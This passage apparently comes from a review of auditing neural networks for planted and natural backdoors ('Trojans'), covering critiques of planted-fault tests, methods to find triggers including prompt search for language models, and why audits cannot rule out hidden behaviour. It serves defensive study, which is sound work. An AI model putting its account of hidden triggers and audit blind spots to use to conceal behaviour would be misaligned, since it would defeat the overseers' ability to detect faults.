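Defenders of planted faults reply that the tests set a minimum standard. Casper and colleagues call them "a basic sanity check", and Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in a simple, favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a good reason not to trust a tool that fails, but it assumes that the planted fault is the easier case. If planting has damaged the model, the tool may fail mainly because of that damage. Testing each tool on several versions of the same fault,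 as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, would help to show whether the tool or the damage is responsible.

Synthesis has also found faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues searched a large collection of photographs for natural patches that affect an ordinary classifier similarly to synthesised ones. They found, for example, that pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle can make the classifier label the bicycle a tricycle. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them much like planted ones.

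### Checking, discovering and ruling out faults

An explanation of a single prediction can help check for a suspected fault if the input contains the suspected feature. The analyst should also explain the output that the feature is supposed to affect. Since attributions often highlight features that a network ignores, the analyst should settle the question by changing the feature and running the network again. If the suspected feature is a concept with no fixed position, TCAV is more suitable than a heatmap.

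To discover an unknown fault, an analyst needs an input that triggers it. If the data already contain such inputs, grouping attributions can reveal the fault, as when SpRAy found the tag in the horse pictures. Otherwise, the analyst needs a method that creates inputs, such as trigger inversion for image classifiers or automatic prompt writing for language models. A clean version of the network makes the search much easier.

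None of these methods can rule a fault out. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that finds 58 percent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent. Ruling out a fault requires a proof that covers every input, such as showing that a postcode feature has no effect because its outgoing weights are all zero. An auditor has to state the fault precisely before attempting such a proof.
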